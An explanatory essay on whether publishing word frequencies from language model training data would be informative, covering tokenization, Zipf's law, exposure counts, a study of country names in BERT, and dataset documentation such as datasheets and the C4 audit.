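# Reporting word frequencies in language model training data: what it would and would not reveal

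## What a word frequency is and how it relates to training

A word frequency is the number of times a word occurs in a body of text. Linguists, dictionary makers and language teachers have long compiled such counts. Researchers now also use them to study language models, which developers train on very large collections of text that outsiders can seldom inspect. Some researchers have asked developers to publish how often each word occurs in those collections, since the counts might explain something about the models. Whether they would do so depends on how training works and on what exactly one counts.

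### Pretraining and tokens

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the idea with the text "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A program can generate text by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the prediction again.

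Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a corpus, the collection of text it learns from, and has it predict each word in turn. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion units of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning system through post-training, in which it learns from sample instructions with responses, pairs of answers ranked by quality, and problems with checkable solutions. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters but keeps the training data secret. Outsiders can count the training words directly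 only if the model is fully open, meaning that the developer also publishes the data and code.

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) run it on six words: "set new new renew reset renew". The algorithm first joins "n" and "e", which occur together four times, then adds the "w". A few steps later, "new" and "renew" are single tokens, while "reset" is still split into "re" and "set". On a real corpus, with tens of thousands of steps, most English words become single tokens and rarer ones stay in pieces. Word frequency therefore affects which tokens a model uses before the model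 has learned anything.

The common rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of a word is a poor estimate for rare words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) sampled 10,000 random words from WordNet, a large English lexical database, and found averages of 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. Many tokenizers also use more tokens per word for languages other than English. Jurafsky and Martin show a Spanish recipe sentence whose 16 words become 33 tokens.

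For this reason, a table of token counts is a poor substitute for a table of word counts. Suppose a tokenizer has no single token for Tuvalu and splits it into "Tu", "val" and "u". The count for "val" then includes every other word containing that piece, and no row shows how often the corpus names Tuvalu. Token counts can also be misleadingly low. *MinGram* (2026), a paper on tokenizer design, lists the rarest tokens that byte-pair encoding produced for a corpus called ClimbMix, including "Palestin", with 18 occurrences in the full corpus, and "lawsu", with 17. The complete words most likely have their own tokens, and the fragments appear only in leftovers such as misspellings, so these counts don't show how often the corpus mentions Palestinians or lawsuits.

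Even the size of a corpus changes with the tokenizer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, counts 5.93 trillion tokens in the model's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix. *SwaFlow* (2026) counts 6.35 trillion, using a different tokenizer and leaving in a small amount of repeated text.

Counting words avoids these problems, but a count means little unless its compiler explains how they defined a word. The compiler has to decide whether "They" and "they" are the same word, and whether "I'm" is one word or two. Chinese puts no spaces between words, and Jurafsky and Martin give a short sentence about Yao Ming that has three words under one published standard and five under another.

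### The basic counts on a short text

Take a corpus of three documents, each one sentence long:

1. The ferry left the harbour at noon.
2. The second ferry reached the harbour after the first ferry.
3. Rain fell on the harbour all day long.

Leaving aside capitals and punctuation, the corpus has 25 words of running text and 16 different words. Four of them show the main counts.

| Word | Term frequency | Relative frequency | Document frequency |
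|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 24% | 3 |
| harbour | 3 | 12% | 3 |
| ferry | 3 | 12% | 2 |
| noon | 1 | 4% | 1 |

Term frequency is the number of times a term occurs in the whole corpus. Relative frequency is that number divided by the length of the corpus, here 25, which allows comparison between corpora of different sizes. Document frequency is the number of documents that contain the term.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. A single word or token is a unigram, and a pair such as "the harbour" is a bigram. Dividing one n-gram count by another gives a simple way to predict the next word. In the sample, "the" occurs six times and "harbour" follows it three times, so the bigram estimate of the probability of "harbour" after "the" is 50%, compared with 12% if one ignores the preceding word.

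A co-occurrence count records how often two terms appear together within a stated stretch of text. If one document contains "ferry" and "harbour" once each, and another contains "ferry" twice and "harbour" once, then counting documents gives two and counting pairs of occurrences within each document gives three. If the words must be side by side, and they never are in these documents, the count is zero. Published co-occurrence counts differ for reasons like these, so comparing them requires checking the stretch of text each one used.

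Words with nearly the same total count can differ widely in document frequency, the number of documents they appear in. In the British National Corpus, "gastric" occurs 2,085 times and "desirable" 2,084 times, so a reader with only the raw list would take both for equally ordinary English words. Serge Sharoff, in *Robust frequency lists*, reports that "desirable" appears in 975 documents and "gastric" in only 70, because a small part of the corpus came from a single gastroenterology journal. He estimates how often a word normally occurs in a document and caps the count in any document that exceeds that estimate. This lowers the count for "desirable" slightly, to 1,858, and the count for "gastric" to 154.

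### Zipf's law

Of the 16 different words in the ferry text, 13 occur once. Large corpora are similarly lopsided. Under Zipf's law, if words are ranked from most to least frequent, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, or f(r) ≈ C/r, where r is the rank and C is a constant for the corpus. The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who observed the pattern in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to Jean-Baptiste Estoup in 1916. In the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times. From that count, the law predicts about 35,000 occurrences for the second word and 23,300 for the third. The actual counts are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and".

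If Zipf's law held exactly in a corpus with V different words, the k most frequent would make up a share H(k)/H(V) of the text, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For a million different words, H(V) is about 14.4. H(1,000) is about 7.5, so the 1,000 most frequent words, 0.1% of the vocabulary, would make up roughly half of the text. The rarer half of the vocabulary, 500,000 words, would make up less than 5%.

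New rare words keep appearing as a corpus grows. The number of different words grows a little faster than the square root of the corpus's length, a pattern known as Heaps' law, so a corpus a hundred times longer has roughly ten times the vocabulary or more. Much of the growth comes from names and technical terms.

Zipf's law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg. One version passed a statistical test on more than 40% of them, which is impressive for a law of language, but it failed on many others. A more important limitation for a frequency report is that nearly every large corpus has about the same curve, so the curve reveals little about any particular corpus. The information is in which words fall where on the curve, which Zipf's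 law does not specify.

### Raw counts and exposure counts

Developers rarely train a model on every document exactly once. They train on some sources several times and on only part of others. A word's raw count, which is how often it occurs in the stored text, can therefore differ from its exposure count, which is how often it occurs in the text used for training, counting repeats.

Suppose a word occurs 2,000 times in source A, which the developer repeats four times, and 5,000 times in source B, of which the developer samples 30%. The raw count is 2,000 + 5,000 = 7,000. The expected exposure count is 2,000 × 4 + 5,000 × 0.3 = 9,500. Source A supplies 29% of the raw count but 84% of the expected exposure, so anyone who studied the word's typical contexts in the stored text would mostly see examples from source B, even though the model would mostly encounter the word in source A.

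The figure of 9,500 is an expected value because the sample from B is random. How much the actual count is likely to differ from it depends on document frequency. If the 5,000 occurrences are in 5,000 separate documents, the number in the sample will typically be within about 30 of 1,500. If they are in 50 documents with 100 occurrences each, the typical deviation is more than 300.

*Olmo 3* gives the sizes of its sources before and after mixing, which makes it possible to work out the average multiplier for each.

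| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the training mix | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Maths web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

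Two words with the same raw count, one found only on the maths pages and the other only on general web pages, would differ about eightfold in exposure. These repetition rates are averages. Within the web pages, the developers sorted documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and repeated the better grades more often, up to seven times. Under one example curve in the report, the lowest-quality 40% of documents are discarded. Multiplying raw counts by a single rate for each source would therefore still give the wrong exposure count for a word that is typical of high-quality or low-quality pages.

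Raw counts also depend on whether duplicates have been removed from the stored text. The Olmo 3 team removed them before any mixing, which cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A raw count taken before that step would have been far higher for boilerplate. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that more than 60% of documents in The Pile, an older public corpus, are duplicates, and attributed this to deliberate oversampling. Because the stored text already includes those repeats, a raw count over The Pile is partly an exposure count.

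Models that share a corpus can also differ in how many times they train on it. The three larger OLMo 2 models share a pretraining corpus, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 1 pass over it for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.2 for the 13-billion and 1.5 for the 32-billion. In *SwaFlow*, a run of 2 trillion tokens on Dolma 3 Mix used only about 27% to 34% of each source.

### Why frequency might be a clue

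Each time a word occurs in the training text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that word more probable in its context. A word or name that occurs often therefore has more chances to influence the model, and in more varied contexts, than one that occurs only a few times.

There is good evidence that models learn word frequencies, at least in the narrow sense of predicting words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved stages of models in training. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that, of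 the n-gram statistics it tested, single-word frequency was the easiest to read from the internal states of the two models it studied.

Michaelov and colleagues found that a model's predictions first follow single-word frequency and later follow longer and longer n-grams. The correlation with shorter n-grams declines as training continues, and it declines further in larger models. The single-word counts in a plain word list therefore match a model's predictions best early in training, before any developer would release the model. Predicting the next word is also very different from knowing a fact or doing arithmetic.

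### What a frequency report could look like

The simplest report is a ranked word list with a count beside each word. Researchers already use such lists. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models put split words back together, took some of its test words from a table of about 333,000 entries derived from Google's web text. Sharoff offers a list for OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. A list is small and anyone can read it, but compilers tend to leave out rare words, which by Zipf's law make up most of the vocabulary. Google's n-gram collection, drawn from a trillion words, includes only words that occur at least 40 times.

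A table of n-grams keeps some of the word order but needs many more rows. Elazar and colleagues computed the 10,000 most common n-grams of lengths one, two, three and ten for ten corpora. The most common 10-gram in The Pile was ten dashes in a row. The top of such a table is much more useful for finding formatting debris than for learning what a corpus is about.

The third possibility is a search tool that returns a count for any word or phrase the user types. Elazar and colleagues built one that reports how many documents contain a term and accepts combined queries, so it can also count the documents in which terms occur together. Michaelov and colleagues got their n-gram counts from infini-gram, a tool that counts any sequence in an indexed corpus. For rare names this is by far the best form, since nobody has to decide in advance which words to list, but someone has to keep the whole corpus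 indexed and the service running. In any of these forms, the numbers are raw counts unless the developer counts over the text as sampled for training or publishes the sampling rates with the counts.

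## Country names in BERT: the study that asked researchers to report word frequencies

*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) compared how well BERT handles the names of different countries. BERT did worse with names that are rare in its training text, and these mostly belong to poor countries. The paper therefore recommended that researchers release training word frequencies so that users can see such imbalances.

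The study examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. Its training text came from English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books. Zhou and colleagues estimated the word counts from a March 2020 download of Wikipedia and existing counts for BookCorpus. Their estimates were about 505,000 occurrences of "India" and 13,800 of "Barbados". The correlation between the frequency of a country's name and the country's gross domestic product (GDP) was r = 0.82, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

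### Three tests of a country's name

Zhou and colleagues tested whether BERT treats country names consistently, keeps them distinct from one another, and predicts them when they are the right answer.

Consistency concerns how the tokenizer handles a name. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 134 have names that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Uzbekistan is a single token, while Andorra is split into "And" and "orra". Single-token names occur about 75,000 times on average, and names split into four or more tokens about 4,300 times. In a linear regression, the logarithm of a name's frequency explained 38% of the variance in its number of tokens, and the fitted line predicts about 1.3 fewer tokens for a name ten times as frequent. The fit would probably be closer without names like "United States", which is very common but always takes at least two tokens. City names follow a similar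 pattern. Among cities with one-word names and more than 100,000 people, BERT's vocabulary includes 53 of the United Kingdom's 64 and one of Nigeria's 89, Lagos.

Some of this inequality carries over into the model. BERT computes an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each token in a sentence. Researchers often represent a split name by averaging the vectors of its pieces, and the more pieces they average, the shorter the resulting vector (r = −0.92). If they use only the first piece's vector, the correlation is weak and positive (r = 0.22). The size of this effect therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose to represent split names after training.

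To measure distinctiveness, Zhou and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between two countries was 0.610 among the rarest tenth of the single-token names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. The paper compares this to journalists' habit of writing about Africa as if it were a single place.

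The comparison of France and Haiti makes the effect look larger than it is. Across all 134 names, frequency explained only 8% of the variance in average similarity. It explained 9% when every name appeared in the same twenty sentences, such as "I live in" followed by the country. The effect therefore doesn't come only from the different sentences in which the names usually appear, but frequency does not explain most of the variation in distinctiveness.

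To test recognition, Zhou and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 country names, hid the name and had BERT fill the gap. They report that BERT recovered 42% of the frequent names and 26% of the rare ones. However, their appendix gives the same two figures for the richest and poorest quarters of countries by GDP. The two groupings must overlap heavily, but they are not identical, and the paper has no separate table by frequency.

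BERT also overused a few names. Since each country was the right answer equally often, any ten of them should make up about 7.5% of the guesses. The ten that BERT predicted most often made up 25%, and the ten it predicted least often made up 2%. Its guesses for "The poorest country in the world is" included China, India and Brazil. Many of the test sentences would fit several countries, so nobody could score 100%. The test also leaves out 59 countries, including some with the rarest names, such as Eswatini, because their names take more than one token and BERT fills each gap with a single token.

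### Two attempted remedies

If the problem is that some names are rare, more training text might help. Zhou and colleagues repeated the gap-filling test with a multilingual version of BERT, which was also trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 other languages, and with RoBERTa, a similar model trained on over 160 gigabytes more text. They also trained BERT further on sentences about particular countries.

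| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa | BERT after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Richest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% | 38% |

RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT, but its gap was larger, at 25 percentage points compared with 16. The study attributes this to the same imbalance in the extra text. After English, the largest Wikipedias by number of articles were German, French and Polish.

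For the further training, they chose 20 countries at random and gave BERT 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each. Accuracy on those countries rose from 31.75% to 44.55%, while accuracy on the others fell from 31.56% to 28.89%. BERT also began to overuse the chosen names, which rose from 17.6% to 44.4% of its guesses, although they make up only 15% of the 134 countries. The average accuracy over the four GDP groups in the table was 31.5% both before and after, so the extra training seems to have improved accuracy on some countries at the expense of others.

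### Frequent words and cosine similarity

The distinctiveness test depends on cosine similarity, a measure that a companion paper gives reason to doubt. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosine similarities with human judgements on more than 5,400 pairs of sentences. Each pair shares a word, and experts had labelled whether the word means the same in both sentences, as "avoid" does in a sentence about avoiding gamblers and one about avoiding a ball. The study counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as "same meaning" and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the frequency of the shared word. In the group with the most frequent words, 54% of the pairs had the same meaning according to the human judgements, but only 25% did according to cosine similarity.

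A likely reason is that BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence, and the vectors of frequent words are more widely scattered. The same research group had noticed this a year earlier in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021). Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky took ten vectors for each word and found that the radius of the smallest sphere containing them rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (r = 0.63). The companion paper found nearly the same correlation in a sample of 39,621 words and gave a geometric argument for two dimensions. Suppose a word's vectors fill a circle whose edge just touches the direction of a second word, and people regard the two words as similar only within a fixed angle of that direction. As the circle grows, it spans a wider range of angles, so a smaller share of the vectors falls within the fixed angle.

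This complicates the result about France and Haiti. If cosine similarity makes frequent words look less alike in general, France may look distinct partly because "France" is a common word, and not because BERT has learned more about France. Zhou and colleagues had no human ratings of how similar the countries are, so they could not separate these explanations.

Accounting for word frequency did little to improve the measure. On another dataset, in which people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10, cosine similarity alone explained 44.3% of the variance in the ratings, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) tried a more elaborate correction, which shrinks each word's vector by an amount that depends on the word's frequency, with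 separate settings for function words such as "the". Recall, the share of same-meaning pairs that the method found, rose from 75% to 84%, but precision, the share of its "same" labels that were correct, fell from 64% to 61%. The correction requires a count for every word, so a frequency report would have at least this practical use. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues approximated their counts from BookCorpus alone.

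Experimental evidence that frequency affects embeddings comes from an older type, which gives each word a single fixed vector. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which preserves every count but destroys the contexts. Similarity between words still depended on their frequency. They also deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was about a thousand times rarer, and with one method "war" and "battle" then appeared more female-associated than "hostess". In these embeddings, however, frequent words look more alike, the opposite of what happens in BERT. A user could therefore learn from a table of counts that similarity scores may be off, but not in which direction.

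### The case for publishing the counts

Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably or fails to recognise that it exists. The authors regard conflating poor countries and failing to predict their names as harms of this kind. They argue that a model trained on ordinary text perpetuates existing inequalities of wealth and power, because the frequency of a country's name follows its GDP so closely. They recommend releasing training word frequencies "to increase transparency and isolate current representational harms", and cite datasheets for datasets as a precedent. They think anyone who builds on a model should be able to find out which topics and entities its training text covers.

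The companion paper adds two practical reasons for reporting word frequencies. Developers can control frequency by changing the training text, so knowing it could lead to a remedy. And as training collections grow, they become harder for outsiders to reproduce, so outsiders depend more on what developers disclose.

The 2021 paper made an earlier version of the same request, asking developers to tell users about "word frequencies and distortions" along with a model's other known limitations. It is more modest about what disclosure could achieve. It says "there is no set of distortions that is ideal or perfect", since even a corpus that mentioned every country equally often would distort the relationships between them. On this view, developers should publish counts to make users aware of a corpus's slant, which no developer can remove entirely.

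The 2022 study also proposed what it calls representational guarantees, minimum standards for how a model treats important names. A developer might guarantee that every country has its own token, that no two countries are too close together in the embedding space, or that the model can produce each name when it is the right answer. The authors expected these guarantees to be difficult to design and left that to future work. Guarantees would constrain the model itself, whereas a frequency report only describes its training text. A developer could meet the token guarantee by adding the missing names to the vocabulary by hand, which would not change how often they appear in the training text.

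### How far the evidence supports it

The abstract of the country study attributes the differences between countries to frequency, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Nobody trained one BERT on text with many mentions of Haiti and another on text with few. Rich and poor countries differ in much more than how often their names appear, including how much detailed writing there is about them and in which languages. Because frequency and GDP are so closely correlated, a sample of 134 countries can't do much to separate these influences. The further training on 20 countries comes closest to an experiment, and it did raise accuracy on those countries. But each added sentence contained facts and context as well as a name, so the gain doesn't show how much the count alone contributes.

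The counts were also imperfect. Zhou and colleagues could reconstruct them only because BERT's sources were public, and they used a copy of Wikipedia more than a year newer than BERT. Counts of a country's name also include the word's other uses, a problem that a published word list would share. In the list of names from their further-training experiment, "Chad" has 38,650 occurrences, more than "Uganda", and "Guinea" has 54,010, more than half as many as "Egypt". Chad is also a man's name, and "Guinea" is part of "Papua New Guinea". The analysis in the 2021 paper had left out both, along with Jordan, Mali and Georgia, because of such double meanings.

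Later work with better counts supports the correlation. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, counted country names in The Pile and weighted each source by how many times the model trained on it, so their counts reflect how often the model saw each name. They gave ten models openings such as "I live in" and compared the probabilities for 127 countries with each country's share of the world's English speakers. GPT-2 assigned "Canada" nine times the probability of "Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

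They call a country erased if the model gives it less than a third of its share, and they add up the shortfalls over all the erased countries S:

ER = Σ p_true · log(p_true / p), for every country in S

Here p_true is the country's share of English speakers and p is the model's probability. For GPT-NeoX, a model trained on The Pile, the score was 0.46. When Schwöbel and colleagues replaced the shares of English speakers with the shares of country mentions in the training text, it fell to 0.08. The model's predictions were much closer to the mentions in its training text than to the distribution of English speakers. The researchers say they have not established the cause experimentally. This is also the result most favourable to word counts, since completing "I live in" tests little more than which names a model assigns a high probability.

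Even a reliable count doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that to establish erasure, one must specify, among other things, what a better output would look like and which social or historical pattern the actual output reproduces. They ask why Schwöbel and colleagues expect a model's probabilities to match the distribution of English speakers rather than, for example, the countries its users come from. The same question applies to a frequency report. Whether 13,800 mentions of Barbados are too few depends on whether one compares them with the country's population, its economy or the needs of the model's users. The list can't settle which comparison to use, but it can help identify names worth testing.

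### Newer models and datasets

BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but tokenizers still build their vocabularies from frequent strings, and some groups' names are still more likely than others' to be single tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined first names in 12 language model tokenizers, using Florida voter registration data to link names to groups. On average, 47.2% of the names associated with non-Hispanic White people were single tokens, compared with 17.6% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black people. The figure for names associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders was 46.4%, so the difference isn't simply between the majority and minorities.

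The link with GDP also appears in the image captions that developers use to train image generators. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions from three large datasets that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a flag. Among the captions whose country they could identify, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The correlation with GDP was 0.82, the same as for BERT's training text. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found a positive association between a country's share of GDP and its visibility in all five of the image-text resources it studied. The shares vary greatly by language, though, and South America's was 26.4% in Spanish captions.

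Basu and colleagues also show that word counts can be a poor measure of which places captions refer to. Between 55% and 58% of the English captions gave no clue to a location. Others mentioned "Buffalo", which may be an animal, or "Cambridge", which may be in England or Massachusetts. In their tests on captions covering about 57,000 towns and cities, simply matching place names had a precision of 0.24. A language model that looked up candidate places in a database and then chose a country reached 0.97. The method can also affect which country ranks first. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) matched country names in the captions of a related dataset and found China first, with 1.78 million images, and the United States third. Basu and colleagues, who also assigned cities to their countries, found the United States first, though they used a different selection of captions.

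More mentions don't necessarily bring more variety either. In the largest of the three datasets, the rank correlation between the number of images from a country and their diversity was 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico, but they were less varied, showing mostly mountains, scenic views and bridges. A count would make Norway look better represented, which would be misleading about variety.

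Studies of what recent language models write and know have had mixed results. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) analysed more than 300,000 travel recommendations and stories from five models. Output for wealthier countries was more distinctive and named more places, and stories set in high-income countries depicted hardship 60% less often than those set in low-income ones. However, *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B answered questions about time and place best for African countries and significantly worse for North America and Oceania, contrary to the paper's hypothesis.

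*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test of national knowledge, asked eight models the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49% to 50% on the other two countries. Since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, the Nigerian score partly measures whether a model has learned that report. The models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom, although the United States is far more prominent online, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that prominence can't explain the lower score on Nigeria. That goes a little too far, because the benefit of extra mentions may level off well before a country is as prominent as the United Kingdom.

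In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues also asked their best-performing model similar questions about all 54 African countries. It scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. These differences are harder to explain by name counts, because a country's name has the same frequency whichever subject the question is about.

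## Datasheets and the audit of the C4 corpus

When Zhou and colleagues recommended publishing word frequencies, they cited datasheets as a precedent. A datasheet mainly explains how and why someone made a dataset, whereas a word frequency measures the text itself. An accurate account of how and why a dataset was made can still give no idea of what the text contains, as happened with C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019. Another team later inspected both the text in C4 and the text that one of its filters had removed.

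### Datasheets and data statements

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a datasheet like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet's questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They include who funded the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it is unsuitable for.

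The questions in a datasheet are meant to help users choose a suitable dataset and to make the dataset's creators think about their choices while they can still change them. Gebru and colleagues did not want the process automated, because the creators would then skip that thinking. They also said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

None of the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" requires word counts, though a developer could add a frequency table under "composition". The closest questions concern the number of instances (documents, in a text corpus), errors and redundancies, and the distribution of any subpopulations that the dataset identifies. The paper warns that a "bag-of-words", a version of a text that discards word order, is unsuitable for tasks that depend on that order. A frequency list has the same limitation.

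*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar document for language data. It covers why the dataset's creators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and in what situation people produced them. It is meant to help readers judge whether a system built on the data will work for other people and other kinds of text. It also has no heading for word counts, although one heading covers genre and topic, which influence vocabulary.

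Bender and Friedman motivate their proposal partly with the example of a sentiment detection system that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than other reviews with similar star ratings. It did so because "Mexican" was associated with negative words in the corpus behind the system's word embeddings. Counts of the words that occur near "Mexican" might have revealed this association, but a list of the writers' ages and native languages probably would not have.

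### The datasheet for the Pile

Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, answered a version of these questions for The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI compiled from 22 sources. They answered some of the questions precisely and said they did not know the answers to others.

| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number of instances | 211,043,181 documents, or 825.18 GiB, with figures for each source |
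| Whether the sources are representative | "we have no idea" |
| Errors and redundancies | Some sources deliberately repeated; unknown noise likely |
| Offensive or upsetting text | "Probably" in every source except GitHub code and a set of maths problems |
| Subpopulations in the web pages | Extent unknown, but the authors expect that there are some |
| Consent of the people in the data | Varies by source |

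The sizes are useful for showing, for example, that The Pile's collection of full-length medical papers, at 90 GiB, is 14 times the size of its English Wikipedia. But they are sizes before any source was repeated. The effective sizes are in a separate paper, *The Pile* (2021), which also reports some measurements of the text, such as the average sentiment of words that occur with terms for different demographic groups.

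The answers about subpopulations are the weakest. For many sources, Biderman and colleagues confirmed that some texts discuss race, gender, religion and so on, but did not indicate how many. Counts of the relevant terms would have given at least a rough answer.

Not every count is informative, however. BookCorpus, one of the two sources of BERT's training text, came with six summary statistics, including a total of 984,846,357 words. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for it years later and got the same total. They also found that its 11,038 books included only 7,185 different ones, and that some appeared five times. A word frequency list would not have exposed the duplicates, because a name that occurs 100 times in each of three copies of a novel has the same count as a name that occurs 300 times in a single novel.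 Counts of whole sentences were more informative. One notice, which asks readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy, occurred 788 times.

### What the C4 audit found

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the corpus, briefly describes the filters. For example, they removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and pages containing any word on a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words.

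C4's creators released scripts for rebuilding it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a publicly downloadable copy and a searchable index. They argued that documentation of a web corpus should cover where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed, and they examined all three for C4.

Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these are probably machine translations. Other patents are scans of paper documents and contain spelling errors from automatic text recognition. The audit also found 33.9 million tokens from US military sites. These sources are surprising, but they make up a small part of C4. The roughly 90,700 patents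 are about 0.02% of its documents.

The pages in C4 come disproportionately from servers in the United States, which hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, since many sites use data centres abroad.

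Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the test questions of common benchmarks, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. For tests that require a model to write something, they looked for the reference answers, which a model could memorise. They found 24.9% of the short summaries in the TIFU benchmark and 15.5% of the news summaries in XSum, but only 1.9% of TIFU's long summaries. For other tests, they found inputs without the answers, in proportions ranging from 1.8% to 53.6%. Both extremes came from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. A word list could not have revealed this, because the words in a test question also occur throughout the rest of the corpus.

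### The banned-word filter

The list of banned words was made to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described it as about 400 words, mostly related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. They predicted that it would also suppress pages by and for LGBTQ people. Dodge and colleagues could test this because they had also built a version of C4 without this one filter.

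| Version of the corpus | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All filters except the banned-word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

The banned-word filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages it kept. One likely reason is that a longer page is more likely to contain a banned word, whatever its topic.

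Many of the removed pages were not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care.

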